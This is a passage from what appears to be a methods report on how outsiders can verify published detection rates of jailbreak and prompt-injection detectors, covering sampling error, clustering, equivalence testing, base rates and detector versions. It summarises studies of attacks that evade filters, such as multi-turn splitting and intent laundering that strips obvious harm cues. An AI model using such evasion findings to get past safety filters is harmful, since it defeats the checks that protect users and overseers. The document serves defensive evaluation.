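If labels are sufficient, a detector should catch the same share of any two sets of attacks in the same cell. Some of the best evidence that coarse labels are not sufficient comes from attacks with identical content. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) wrote attacks that they could send as either one message or several, with almost no change to the text. Averaged over eight models, the success rates were similar, at 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several, but the attacks that succeeded often differed between the two forms. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one form, half worked in only one.

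Gibbs and colleagues also tested two filters, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and their own simple judge, each running on two OpenAI models. The figures below for the multi-message version are for filters that read each message separately. An attack counted as detected if the filter flagged any of its messages. The last column is for harmless conversations in the same unusual format.

| Filter | Attacks detected, one message | Attacks detected, several messages | Harmless conversations flagged |
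|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo with GPT-3.5 | 50.0% | 54.5% | 0% |
| NeMo with GPT-4 | 48.2% | 100% | 96.1% |
| Judge with GPT-3.5 | 72.8% | 94.8% | 6.4% |
| Judge with GPT-4 | 85.9% | 100% | 2.1% |

NeMo with GPT-4 shows the largest difference, almost 52 points, but it flagged nearly everything that arrived in several messages, including harmless conversations. The judge with GPT-4 is better evidence because it flagged few of the harmless conversations, and its detection rate was still 14 points higher when attacks came in several messages. The counting rule may explain part of the difference, since a filter that reads ten messages has ten chances to flag one. The models are now long out of date, but the difficulty remains for any label record that leaves out the number of messages, and a phase count doesn't replace that number.

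Attacks with the same tactic label can differ even more. *Jailbreak Foundry* sorts its attacks into five classes by how they package the request. Against GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, one attack in the obfuscation class succeeded 94% of the time and another never did. These figures measure attack success, not detection, but an outsider who substituted the second attack for the first would have little reason to expect the same detection rate.

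In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) report that the success of an attack strategy varied widely between models. They work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI, and they ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks against 15 closed models. The five strategies they compared had similar average success rates, from 20.04% to 29.89%, but within each strategy, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by between 79.51 and 89.25 percentage points. The attackers could adapt to the replies, so the models did not all receive the same text. The prompts were also deliberately difficult.

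Conley and Chang did not test detectors. But if detectors vary nearly as much, an outsider can't estimate a closed detector's rate for role-play attacks from published tests of other filters. Knowing that role play succeeds slightly more often on average than gradual escalation wouldn't help much either.

Wording matters too, even when the harmful request stays the same. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that two popular collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, are full of words and phrases that make the harm obvious. They used a language model to remove these cues from the requests while keeping the aim and the details. Across ten models, the average success rate rose from 3.86% to 87.54% for AdvBench and from 10.55% to 79.10% for HarmBench.

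The rewriting sometimes changed the setting of a request as well as its words, so it may no longer have been the same request. Golchin and Wetter partly address this by counting an attack as successful only if the answer was both unsafe and practical. They measured refusals by models, and a detector that recognises the purpose of a request may cope better. But a label record with the harm topic and the number of the base request would be the same for the original and rewritten versions, even though any detector that relies on obvious words would catch many more of the originals. A company could reduce this problem by publishing the share of its attacks that contain words from a public list. A program can calculate this share, and it gives attackers little help.

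### Who or what wrote the attacks

Outsiders will probably use language models to write most of a rebuilt corpus, because writing hundreds of conversations by hand is slow. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* They adapted the research detector GradSafe to conversations and tested it on the 537 attacks by Scale AI's human red teamers and on 149 successful attacks in which a language model gradually escalated the conversation. The harmless items were 2,000 real chatbot conversations of about the same lengths as the human attacks.

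The AUC was 0.76 for the human attacks. For the automated attacks, it was about 0.50, no better than guessing, when the detector scored one message at a time. The two sets also differ in their tactics, so the gap in AUC isn't due only to who wrote the attacks. But the description "multi-turn, successful" would fit both sets.

Machine-written harmless conversations distorted the results in the opposite direction. When Sheta and colleagues replaced the real harmless conversations with 183 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about cooking, travel and similar topics, the AUC for the human attacks rose from 0.76 to 0.98. The Gemini conversations were polished, inoffensive and mostly very short. A threshold that worked well on them wrongly flagged more than 90% of the real harmless conversations.

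Language models also leave identifiable traces in what they write. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It seems to have relied largely on word choice, since shuffling the words hardly reduced its accuracy. Yet it was still right more than 90% of the time after another model had rephrased or translated the texts. The texts were ordinary answers by models from 2024, not attacks, but there is no obvious reason why attacks would lack such traces.

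A detector can learn to rely on these traces. Suppose a company uses the same language model to write the attacks that train its detector and the attacks that test it. The detector may learn to recognise phrases that model often uses, and will then do well on the company's test. An outsider who uses a different model will measure a lower detection rate, even if the tactics and lengths match perfectly. This may partly explain why the detector mentioned earlier caught far more of the persuasion attacks written by GPT-3.5 than of those written by Llama 2.

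Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured a similar effect for whole datasets. Fomin trained detectors on the internal activity of a language model as it read prompts from 18 public collections of attacks and harmless prompts. The AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it. Another classifier could tell which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. The detectors had evidently learned, in part, what each collection looked like. A company's own test corpus may have the same advantage over a rebuilt one if the company trained the detector on attacks from the same source.

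The drop can be much larger for individual products. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open filters on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while one of IBM's filters lost only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some developers had trained on the public prompts. That may well be right, but the new prompts may also have been harder, because they used different disguises, such as business and research settings.

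An outsider can reduce the influence of any one writer by having several language models and some people write the attacks, and reporting the detection rate for each. If the rates are similar, the choice of writer probably has little effect on this detector. Changing the randomness setting of a single model is not enough, because Sun and colleagues could barely distinguish texts that one model had written under different settings. The company should say which model wrote its own attacks, which would take little effort.

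The harmless items should come from the same writers as the attacks, or the detector may score well by telling writers apart instead of recognizing attacks. Some developers do something similar in training. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production filter that is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples of each new form of attack, so that it does not treat the form itself as unsafe.

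### Attacks that change with time

Which jailbreaks people use also changes over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its detection rate fell by only about five points, from 99.8% to 94.5%, but the share of jailbreaks it missed rose 27-fold, from 0.2% to 5.5%.

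Part of the dataset is simulated. Many of the jailbreaks come from archived copies of a website where users posted prompts and voted on them, and Piet and colleagues sampled each day's attacks in proportion to the votes. They included only jailbreaks that people wrote, that fit in a single message, and that work for many different requests. Multi-turn or automated attacks may change at a different rate. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes attackers' changing strategies as a central challenge for detectors, so the problem continued after 2023.

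Some of the increase in missed attacks may come from new tactics and some from new wording for old ones. An outsider could use label records to identify a change in tactics and reweight the results to allow for it, but the records would not show a change in wording. Someone who rebuilds a two-year-old corpus will probably write role-play attacks as people write them now, and a detector from that time may miss more of these than it missed of the originals. That would not mean the company's published rate was wrong. If the company has since updated the detector, it could miss either more or fewer of the rebuilt attacks. Piet and colleagues found that retraining a detector weekly on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the share of missed attacks from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

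Label records should include the date each attack was written. The outsider could then add some public attacks from the same period as the originals and compare the detection rates for old and new attacks with the same labels. A higher rate for the old ones would suggest that age matters, though it could also mean that the developer trained the detector on them.

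## How many attacks are needed to confirm a detection rate

Detection rates on two equivalent corpora can differ by chance alone. How much they can differ depends on the number of attacks and how similar the attacks are to each other.

### The margin of error

Suppose a detector flags 276 of 300 attacks, or 92%, and that the attacks are independent, so that the verdict on one doesn't help to predict the verdict on another. The textbook 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is

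$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ is the number of attacks. Here it gives 92% plus or minus 3.1 points. If testers repeated the test many times with new attacks of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

This formula works badly for small tests and for rates close to 100%, and detector tests often have both. If a detector catches 49 attacks out of 50, the interval runs from 94.1% to an impossible 101.9%. If it catches all 50, the interval has zero width. Anglin (2026) simulated such tests in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. With high rates and fewer than 50 items, the supposed 95% intervals often contained the true rate less than 90% of the time, and in some cases 60% or less.

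The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the possible true rate instead of the observed one. The formula is

$$\frac{n\hat p + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\tfrac{1}{4}z^2}}{n+z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 49 detections out of 50 attacks, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 89.5% to 99.6%. For 276 out of 300, it runs from 88.4% to 94.6%, which is close to the interval from the textbook normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that kind of approximation below a few hundred items. Since the Wilson interval needs no extra data, a tester might as well always use it.

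Anglin also calculated how many items a test needs for a given margin, using an interval closely related to the Wilson interval. For a detection rate, only the attacks, not the harmless items, count towards these numbers.

| True detection rate | Attacks for a margin of 5 points | Attacks for a margin of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 93 | 314 |

Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many attacks.

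### When the detector misses nothing

A detector that catches all 300 attacks in a test may still miss other attacks of the same kind. If its true miss rate is $q$, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent attacks is $(1-q)^n$. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 attacks, that chance is 4.9%, so a tester can only just rule out a miss rate of 1% with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates the 95% upper limit on the miss rate as $3/n$ when the detector misses none of the $n$ attacks.

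*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to tests in which a model produces no harmful output, and it works just as well for missed attacks. With no events in 520 trials, the upper limit on the event rate is 0.57%, and with none in 2,100 it is 0.14%. Getting the limit below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no events.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a buyer thinks a detector is equally likely to miss 1% or 0.5% of attacks. After 300 attacks with no misses, the odds are about 4.5 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result moves the odds only to about 1.16 to 1. A clean test of this size therefore provides decent evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

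Comparing two detectors takes even more attacks. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 trials per detector to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 1% to 0.5%. A company claiming that improvement for its new version would need a far larger test than most of those in the public record.

### Attacks that resemble each other

A detector that misses one variant of a base request is more likely to miss the others. Suppose that $m$ variants share each base request and that $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts on two variants of the same request. The variance of the detection rate is then larger than for independent attacks by a factor called the design effect:

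$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If the 300 attacks are six variants each of 50 base requests, and the correlation is 0.4, the design effect is $1 + 5 \times 0.4 = 3$. The 300 attacks then give as much information as 100 independent ones, and the margin for a 92% detection rate grows from about 3 points to about 5. The effective number of attacks would be 300 if the correlation were zero and 50 if it were 1, since all six variants of a request would then always get the same verdict.

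With a correlation of 0.4 and a miss rate of 8%, a detector that misses one variant of a request has a 45% chance of missing any other variant of it ($0.08 + 0.4 \times 0.92$). A chance that high seems quite possible for attacks that differ only in wording. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, the raw number of answers was more than five times the effective sample size because many answers came from the same prompts.

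Adding more variants of each request hardly helps. With 50 base requests and a correlation of 0.4, doubling the corpus from 300 to 600 attacks raises the effective number only from 100 to 111, and no number of variants can raise it above 125. Writing three variants each of 100 requests keeps the total at 300 attacks but gives an effective number of 167. An outsider with limited time should therefore write more base requests and fewer variants of each.

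A tester who has the individual verdicts can measure how strongly errors on related attacks are correlated instead of assuming a value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes how to do this with clustered standard errors. Suppose the detector misses 24 of the 300 attacks, for a detection rate of 92%. The clustered margin of error is 2.3 points if the misses are single variants of 24 different requests, but 7.5 points if they are all six variants of four requests.

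This correction needs about 50 requests to work well. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, gives roughly 50 groups as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 groups, statistical tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no misses. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each base request has its own miss rate. With 50 requests, six variants each and a correlation of 0.4, that model raises the upper limit on the miss rate after no misses from 1% to about 2%. If all the variants of a request always got the same verdict, the limit would be about 6%. All the verdicts are the same in a test with no misses, so the tester can't estimate the correlation from it and has to take it from another test or assume a high value.

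### What the labels have to reveal about related attacks

A company that publishes only label records should therefore show which attacks share a base request. The record for attack 17 does this with a number. But attacks can also resemble each other because they share an author or a template, and that record has no field for either.

Shared templates can reduce the effective sample more than shared base requests, because more attacks may share each one. If the company made its 300 attacks from five templates, with 60 attacks each, a correlation of only 0.1 between attacks that share a template gives a design effect of 6.9 and an effective sample of about 43. Readers who knew only the base requests would think the result much more precise than it is. The company could add arbitrary codes for each attack's author and template, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from them.

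From these codes, an outsider can tell which attacks are grouped together, but not how strongly the verdicts within each group agree. The company can publish either the verdict for each attack or its own calculation of the clustered margin.

Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading AI models and found only one harmful-output rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the nine described how far the trials depended on each other. In one of them, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal for four of 328 prompts, a rate of 1.2% with an interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, and readers can't work out how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, is unknown.

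### Repeated runs are not new attacks

Corll warns against what ecologists call pseudo-replication, which means counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of several. Someone who runs four AI models on three tasks has 12 results but not 12 independent cases, because the four runs of each task share its structure and the places where an attacker can insert instructions. Corll wants papers to name the unit they treat as independent, which in this example is the task.

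Counting repeated runs of the same attack as separate attacks can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Corll had three suitable attack tasks to compare with six harmless cases. Even if all three attacks scored higher than every harmless case, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 84, because there are 84 ways to choose three items from nine. Counting 12 runs of the three tasks as 12 attacks would make the probability of the same result appear to be 1 in 18,564. Corll concluded that the available tasks could not support a firm statistical claim and reported that part of the work only as a description.

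Kaur counts an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, as having run one trial. An independent second trial would start over with a different person, or at least with nothing kept from the first.

Repeating an attack is still useful if a detector's verdicts vary from run to run, as those of a language model may. Suppose an outsider sends each of 300 attacks five times, and the correlation between verdicts on the same attack is 0.8. The 1,500 verdicts then estimate the detection rate about as precisely as one verdict on each of 357 independent attacks, a small gain in precision for five times as many queries. But the repeats also show how often the detector's verdicts on the same attack differ, which a single run cannot show.

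Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeating attacks can raise their success rates, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the size of the rise depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2. With one answer per request, the success rate was 0% under all three judging methods. When they collected 100 answers per request and scored each request by its best answer, the success rate was 100% under a method that looked only for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under a language model with detailed scoring instructions. An informal manual review gave about 42%.

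With 50 requests, the interval around the 50% result runs from 37% to 63%, so sampling error can't explain most of the gap between 50% and 100%. The rest of the gap comes from what each method counts as success. The disagreement was larger in the main experiment, which covered eight attack methods and three models. The refusal-phrase method counted 144 of 150 attacks translated into less common languages as successful, while the language model counted 4.

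Nguyen and colleagues ran the complete experiment only once, and they point out that the 100 answers per request count as a single experiment. Their study shows that answers vary within a run, but not how much the overall rates would vary between runs, so they make no claims of statistical significance. If a detector's verdicts vary randomly, an outsider replicating its detection rate should run the whole test at least twice and report the rate from each run.

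### Attacks as a sample of possible attacks

A claim about the tested attacks alone has no sampling error, so all these intervals concern the broader claim about other attacks of the same kind. The same distinction matters in research on language. An experimenter who compares reactions to ten nouns and ten verbs usually wants a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. But many experimenters used to treat only the participants as a sample and the words as fixed, so their statistics applied only to those 20 words. Herbert Clark named this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Forster and Dickinson ran follow-up simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that common tests could, in extreme cases, indicate nonexistent effects at least ten times as often as intended.

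The mistake has persisted in other fields. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments and found 63 that should have treated the pictures, words or other stimuli as a sample. They knew of no such experiment that had treated both participants and stimuli as samples. They also simulated experiments in which the stimuli differed moderately in their effects. The correct analysis reduced the apparent strength of the result by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants made the conventional analysis more misleading because it lowered the estimated error while the result still depended on the same few stimuli.

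A tester who runs many detectors, or one detector many times, on the same few attacks makes the same mistake. *The generalizability crisis* extends the argument to tasks and research sites, which psychologists also rarely treat as samples. The argument also applies to the people who write attacks. If one person wrote all 300 attacks, the results may support a conclusion about that person's attacks, but with a sample of one author, no formula can estimate how much the detection rate would change with another.

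A narrow interval accounts only for uncertainty from chance, so the detection rate can still be misleading if the corpus differs systematically from the one it is supposed to match. Kaur makes the same point about deployment, arguing that a test that finds no harm puts an upper bound on the rate of harm only for prompts like those tested. Applying that bound to other prompts requires a further assumption about how they relate to the tested ones.

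### No significant difference does not mean equal

Suppose a vendor reports a detection rate of 92% on 500 attacks, and a replication finds 90% on 300, all of them independent. The difference is 2 points and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{500} + \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{300}} \approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1 points. An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference, since chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. It would be tempting to announce that the replication confirmed the vendor's rate. But a test with very few attacks would almost never find a significant difference, so by that standard the easiest way to confirm a rate would be to run a tiny replication.

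To confirm a vendor's detection rate, an outsider has to test for equivalence, by showing that the difference between the vendor's rate and their own is smaller than some margin. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, the first test checks whether the data rule out the vendor's rate being at least 5 points higher, and the second whether they rule out its being at least 5 points lower. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the rates count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within the margin. As *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains, the procedure shifts the burden of proof onto whoever claims that two things are equal.

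In the example, the 90% interval runs from −1.5 to +5.5 points. The second test succeeds easily but the first narrowly fails, so the replication used too few attacks to show either that the rates are equal within 5 points or that they differ.

The interval would fit inside a margin of 6 points. The outsider therefore has to fix the margin before seeing any results, because almost any replication could succeed with a wide enough one. Researchers often omit this step. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed AI model performs as well as the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance, or with item-by-item results for the tasks in question.

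Choosing the margin requires judging what difference would matter. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points because the groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart, and it also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. That reasoning doesn't apply to a detector with a 92% detection rate. A fall of 5 points would raise its miss rate from 8% to 13%, so over 60% more attacks would get through. A buyer might reasonably insist on a margin of 2 or 3 points.

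If the margin is too small, no number of new attacks will give the replication a good chance of succeeding. Suppose the true rates are both 92%. The outsider needs about 510 independent attacks for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points of the vendor's result. With a margin of 3 points, even an unlimited number would give only a 59% chance, because the vendor's rate is itself an uncertain estimate from 500 attacks. If the vendor's attacks have a design effect of 3, no number of new attacks gives an 80% chance even with a margin of 5 points. An outsider should therefore do this calculation before writing any attacks.

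A rerun on the same attacks needs far fewer attacks than a test on new ones, because the tester can compare the two verdicts on each attack. The number needed depends on the share of verdicts that change between runs, not on the detection rate. If 4% change, about 140 attacks give an 80% chance of confirming that the two detection rates are within 5 points of each other.

Singh publishes tables of such numbers for compressed models, but they are too low. The formula is meant to give an 80% chance of success when the true rates are equal. Because it accounts for failure in only one of the two tests, the real chance is 60%. Reaching 80% takes about 39% more items.

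### When attacks are rare

Someone who has confirmed both of a detector's rates may still misjudge how it will perform in use, because attacks make up a much smaller share of real traffic than of any test. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector has a detection rate of 92% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million conversations:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
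| Attacks | 100 | 92 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,091 |

Only 92 of the 10,091 flags, or 0.9%, are real attacks. That share would hardly change if the detection rate were 90% instead of 92%, but it would rise to about 8% with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and to about 48% with a rate of 0.01%. For a company whose staff must read every flagged conversation, a small error in the false-positive rate can matter far more than the 2-point difference in detection that the replication was trying to measure.

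A test with 300 harmless items and no false alarms cannot rule out a false-positive rate as high as 1%. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, as in this example, that rate could mean that more than 99% of flags are wrong. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent harmless items without a false alarm, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. Real attacks are much harder to collect. A tester would have to search about three million real conversations to find 300 attacks, so testers usually write their own.

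## Which version and settings of the detector were tested

Even a large replication on a well-matched corpus can't check a company's published detection rate if it tests a different version of the detector or uses different settings. An outsider who measures 80% instead of the published 92% can't tell whether the published rate was wrong, the company has since retrained the detector, or the two tests used different settings.

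### What counts as the same detector

The two tests need the same version of the underlying model, but the threshold can matter just as much. In the study by Tehabsim and colleagues, a slightly lower threshold raised one detection rate from 11.4% to 100%. A company that sets a lower threshold in its test than in its product could publish a detection rate that outsiders can't reproduce.

The decision rule also affects the false-positive rate. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent. If one flagged message flags the whole conversation, the filter will wrongly flag about 40% of harmless conversations with ten messages. The result also depends on whether the filter reads only the latest message, all the user's messages so far, or the chatbot's replies as well.

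A detector may treat languages differently even when its overall rates are similar. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked chatbots to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages and counted the refusals. The chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the pages in English and 2.7% in Chinese translation. But the politically sensitive topic it refused most often differed by language. In English it was freedom of speech in China, and in Chinese it was the persecution of intellectuals.

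Finally, the filter may run alone or alongside a chat model that also refuses requests. OpenAI offers its moderation filter as a separate service, which flagged 2.4% of the pages. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. To approximate what a ChatGPT user would see, Dai and colleagues counted a page as refused if the filter flagged it or the model refused it. These combined refusals fell substantially when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, although the filter was the same. An outsider who saw only the combined result could easily have concluded that OpenAI had relaxed the filter. Many of the models' refusals also seemed to have little to do with harm. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals.

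### The any-turn rule

Qiu and Li (2026) give an example of the effect of a decision rule in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*. They tested two detectors on 568 attacks and 328 harmless conversations from the dataset of Gibbs and colleagues, in both its single-message and multi-message forms.

Both detectors use the same encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers. Qiu and Li trained it to place harmful and harmless texts far apart. One detector is an ordinary classifier trained on these numbers. The other, their own, finds typical points, or prototypes, for each kind of text. It measures a new text's distance $d_h$ to the nearest harmful prototype and $d_b$ to the nearest harmless one, and calculates the score

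$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}},$$

where $T$ controls how sharply the score responds to the distances. It flags the text if $p$ reaches a threshold.

Qiu and Li chose the thresholds on complete prompts and kept them for a replay, in which they ran each detector after every user message. Under the any-turn rule, a conversation counted as flagged if the detector raised a flag after any of those messages.

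| Detector | Text it reads | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Complete prompt | 1.23% | 10.67% |
| Classifier | Latest message only | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier | All user messages so far | 0% | 100% |
| Prototype detector | Complete prompt | 9.86% | 10.98% |
| Prototype detector | Latest message only | 6.34% | 51.22% |
| Prototype detector | All user messages so far | 4.23% | 21.95% |

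The classifier works well on complete prompts but is useless in the replay, even though its detection rate there is 100%. This is probably because a threshold chosen for complete prompts doesn't suit fragments. Adding the history can't help if the classifier already flags the first message, because flags are permanent under the any-turn rule.

The history did help the prototype detector, reducing its false alarms from 168 to 72. All 72 were conversations that used harmful or toxic words for a harmless purpose. The detector flagged none of the 168 completely harmless conversations.

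The results also varied greatly between versions. Qiu and Li saved the encoder after its first phase of training and after each of five further rounds. Between the first and last of these versions, the prototype detector's accuracy on complete prompts fell slightly, from 93.42% to 89.73%. But in the replay with history, its false-positive rate fell from 100% to 21.95%, while the share of missed attacks rose from zero to 4.23%. The threshold had moved from 0.25 to 0.60. Which detector did better depended on the version too. In the replay with history, the classifier had lower rates of both kinds of error than the prototype detector after the fourth round, but after the fifth the classifier flagged everything.

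### An audit of individual decisions

Some detectors have more than two possible verdicts. CASCADE, for example, allows a text, blocks it, or refers it to a person for review. It looks for planted instructions (prompt injection) in text that an AI system reads, such as a tool description. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, their own defence, by going through its recorded decisions one by one. The test had 3,479 attacks and 1,521 harmless texts.

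To report a detection rate, someone has to decide whether a referral counts as a flag.

| Configuration | Measure | Referrals count as flags | Only blocks count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a language model | Detection rate | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| | False-positive rate | 11.70% | 1.51% |
| With a language model reviewing some referrals | Detection rate | 94.77% | 42.28% |
| | False-positive rate | 11.70% | 4.73% |

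Without the language model, CASCADE referred 68.5% of all texts to a person, which a reader can't tell from either rate. Adding the model turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, but all the rates stayed the same under the first convention, so a reader would think the model had no effect.

The make-up of the test set also had a large effect on the results. About two thirds of the texts were other texts placed inside one of five standard frames, and the frame alone showed whether the text was an attack. With referrals counted as flags, the detector had a detection rate of 85.84% and a false-positive rate of 21.13% on the 1,255 distinct texts without a frame.

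The records also did not match the documentation, which describes CASCADE as blocking a text whose score reaches a threshold. In the run without the language model, this rule blocked 24 texts, all among the first 48 requests. When 12 of these texts came up again later, CASCADE referred them instead of blocking them. A component that adjusts the thresholds has a default warm-up period of 50 requests. A tester who sends the same items in a different order could therefore get different verdicts.

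The other 27 blocks came from a component meant to check the AI system's output for leaked credentials, but the program ran it on the first 100 characters of the input. The component reacted to words such as "password", and 23 of the 27 blocked texts were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. These 23 were the only harmless texts CASCADE blocked in that run, so the 1.51% doesn't measure how well it recognises attacks.

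Even the threshold for referral was uncertain. The code contained four candidate values, and the deployment files set it to 0.42. But the program moves some scores to exactly 0.05 or 0.02 below the threshold. The recorded scores clustered at 0.31 and 0.34, which implies a threshold of 0.36.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş wrote CASCADE and had all of its code, but still described it wrongly in two earlier versions of the paper. The first of these reported one component's results as those of the whole system. One audit can't show how common such mistakes are, but a vendor's sincere description of its settings can clearly be wrong. An outsider who tests a closed detector has no decision records to check that description against.

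### Noticing a silent change

Detectors can change without anyone intending it. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

An outsider can watch for changes in a detector by regularly sending it the same harmless or mild items. Dai and colleagues sent their Wikipedia pages to OpenAI's filter every week and to the chat models every two weeks. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, an increase of about four pages out of about ten. OpenAI had announced no change, and neither its filter nor GPT-5 became stricter on the subject.

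Small jumps like this can be chance, because the same page may get different verdicts on different days. After refusals of pages about abortion appeared to increase, Dai and colleagues sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements", which it had not refused before, 75 times. A page with a 75% chance of refusal is answered one time in four, so a single earlier answer is weak evidence that the model's behaviour has changed.

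A tester should run the whole set twice on the first day to see how often verdicts differ when the detector hasn't changed. If 5 out of 500 verdicts differ between those two runs, and 25 differ a month later, the detector has almost certainly changed. Frequent testing needs a stricter standard of evidence, because a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will produce two or three false alarms a year.

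The most informative items are those on which the detector is nearly undecided. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* applies this idea to chat models, using inputs for which two different first words of the answer are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model is enough to change which word it picks. To find them, the tester sends many random inputs three times each, with the randomness setting at its minimum, and keeps those that get different answers. For most of the commercial services in the study, this took fewer than 1,500 requests, and later checks cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also used only the text of the answers.

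The same should work for a detector whose verdicts vary. If it used to flag a harmless question half the time, the chance that it would now flag it ten times out of ten without having changed is about 1 in 1,000. A question that it never came close to flagging probably wouldn't reveal a change.

Harmless probes have two limits. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) note in *CorrectGuard* that a system may behave differently on real traffic than on the probes. A company could also retrain its detector on a new kind of attack without changing its verdicts on harmless questions.

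More importantly, probes can't reveal a change made before the outsider started testing. A company could solve this by publishing some harmless items with the verdicts they received at the time of its own test. Dai and colleagues did something similar with an older version of OpenAI's filter. They reran inputs whose outputs had been recorded in earlier research, got matching outputs, and could therefore date their results for that version to July 2024.

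Dated version names also help, but only if each refers to one fixed version. In 2025, OpenAI's current filter was called "omni-moderation-latest", a name that will refer to different versions over time.

### Statistical tests for a substituted model

Researchers have developed more formal tests for a related problem, in which a company that sells access to a language model secretly supplies a cheaper one. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Their prompt is the single letter "x", and they ask for one token in reply. They repeat this several times in each of two periods and calculate

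$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

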